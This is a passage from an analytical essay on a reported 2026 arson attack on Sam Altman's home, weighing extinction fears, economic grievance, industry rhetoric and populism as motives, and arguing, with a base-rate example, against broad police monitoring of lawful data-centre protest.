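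But many people believe AI is dangerous. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is more than 80 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Fear of extinction may have been necessary in this case, but it can't be enough on its own. Whether the warnings are true also doesn't depend on whether they contributed to an attack.

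Economic anger explains the comments better than it explains the attack. Roytburg points to a bad job market for young people, where 43 per cent of recent graduates work in jobs that need less education than they have. Alex Hanna, who researches technology's effects on society, told her that most people who are angry at AI are ordinary consumers who were promised something better. Hanna thinks that grouping them with people who fear extinction hides what drives the backlash. David Karpf objects to the term "AI populism" for a similar reason.

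The quoted passages do not mention jobs, prices or electricity bills, so they do not support casting Moreno-Gama as a victim of that job market, even though he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. The Indianapolis note is easier to read as a local grievance about data centres, although its author is unknown.

AI executives have often given the same warnings as campaigners. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes Altman talking about scientists who look at their creation and ask "what have we done?", and quotes Musk saying in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". Fortune (2026) argues that years of such talk from the industry fed the public's fear. Lehane's complaint about irresponsible talk could therefore also apply to Altman, his boss. After the attack, Altman himself wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's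 *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026).

The quoted passages from Moreno-Gama's document do not show whether he learned to fear extinction from Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky or a novel. Investigators might be able to find out by using his online posts to trace what he had read.

Altman also suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker may have played a part in the attack. The profile appeared the same week, but Moreno-Gama had probably decided to travel to San Francisco before he could have read it. Maxwell's report implies that he had checked into a hotel there by 6 April, the Monday of that week.

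The attack also followed a series of others on public figures, including two attempts on Trump's life, Thompson's killing and the fatal shooting of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. NCRI's Joel Finkelstein told Fox News that political violence is rising even as murders fall. This trend might help explain why an unstable person with a grievance would think of assassination, but it can't explain why Moreno-Gama chose Altman. His wish to set an example for others fits that explanation, though none of the quoted passages mentions Mangione or any other attacker.

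Judging by the document, Moreno-Gama seems to have believed both that AI would kill everyone and that particular people, including investors, were to blame. Nick Bostrom's version of the extinction story has no villain, so someone who believed only that version would have no reason to attack a chief executive. Moreno-Gama's demand that Altman redeem himself is the kind of moral judgement found in populism. But he doesn't mention a virtuous people or its will in the published passages, so they don't show that he was a populist.

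More generally, *Who Supports Political Violence?* (Armaly and Enders, 2024) found that populism was among the strongest predictors of support for violence in an American survey, along with a sense of victimhood, authoritarianism and white identity. Populism doesn't necessarily cause that support, and most people with populist beliefs are peaceful. Many people who use the anti-elite framing are also not populists, so the finding doesn't apply to them.

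### Police monitoring and lawful protest

Abrams wrote in June that American law enforcement had begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential threat to national security. She objects that this treats a legitimate public concern as a danger. The Justice Department has also argued that Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security, and opponents of its data centres may worry that officials will see them as enemies of the state.

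Arithmetic supports her objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people post against data centres and ten of them are planning violence. A monitoring system correctly flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags just 1 per cent of everybody else. The police then have a list of about

9 + 10,000 = 10,009 people,

of whom fewer than one in 1,000 are dangerous. An officer who treats everyone on the list as a suspect will spend almost all the time investigating people who went to a zoning meeting and complained about their water.

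Monitoring on this scale could also discourage people from using the peaceful methods that work, because residents who think the police are watching them may stay away from meetings. Local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 data centre projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited by Roytburg.

The police have reason to pay attention, since whoever shot at Gibson's house could have killed his son, and Moreno-Gama carried a list of other people's addresses. Abrams accepts this, and proposes that the police focus narrowly on signs of violent intent while politicians respond to the public's concerns about AI and the power of its owners. Under her approach, a post threatening to kill a named person would justify an investigation, but a lawn sign that says "No data centers" would not, even though the Indianapolis gunman left the same words on a doorstep.
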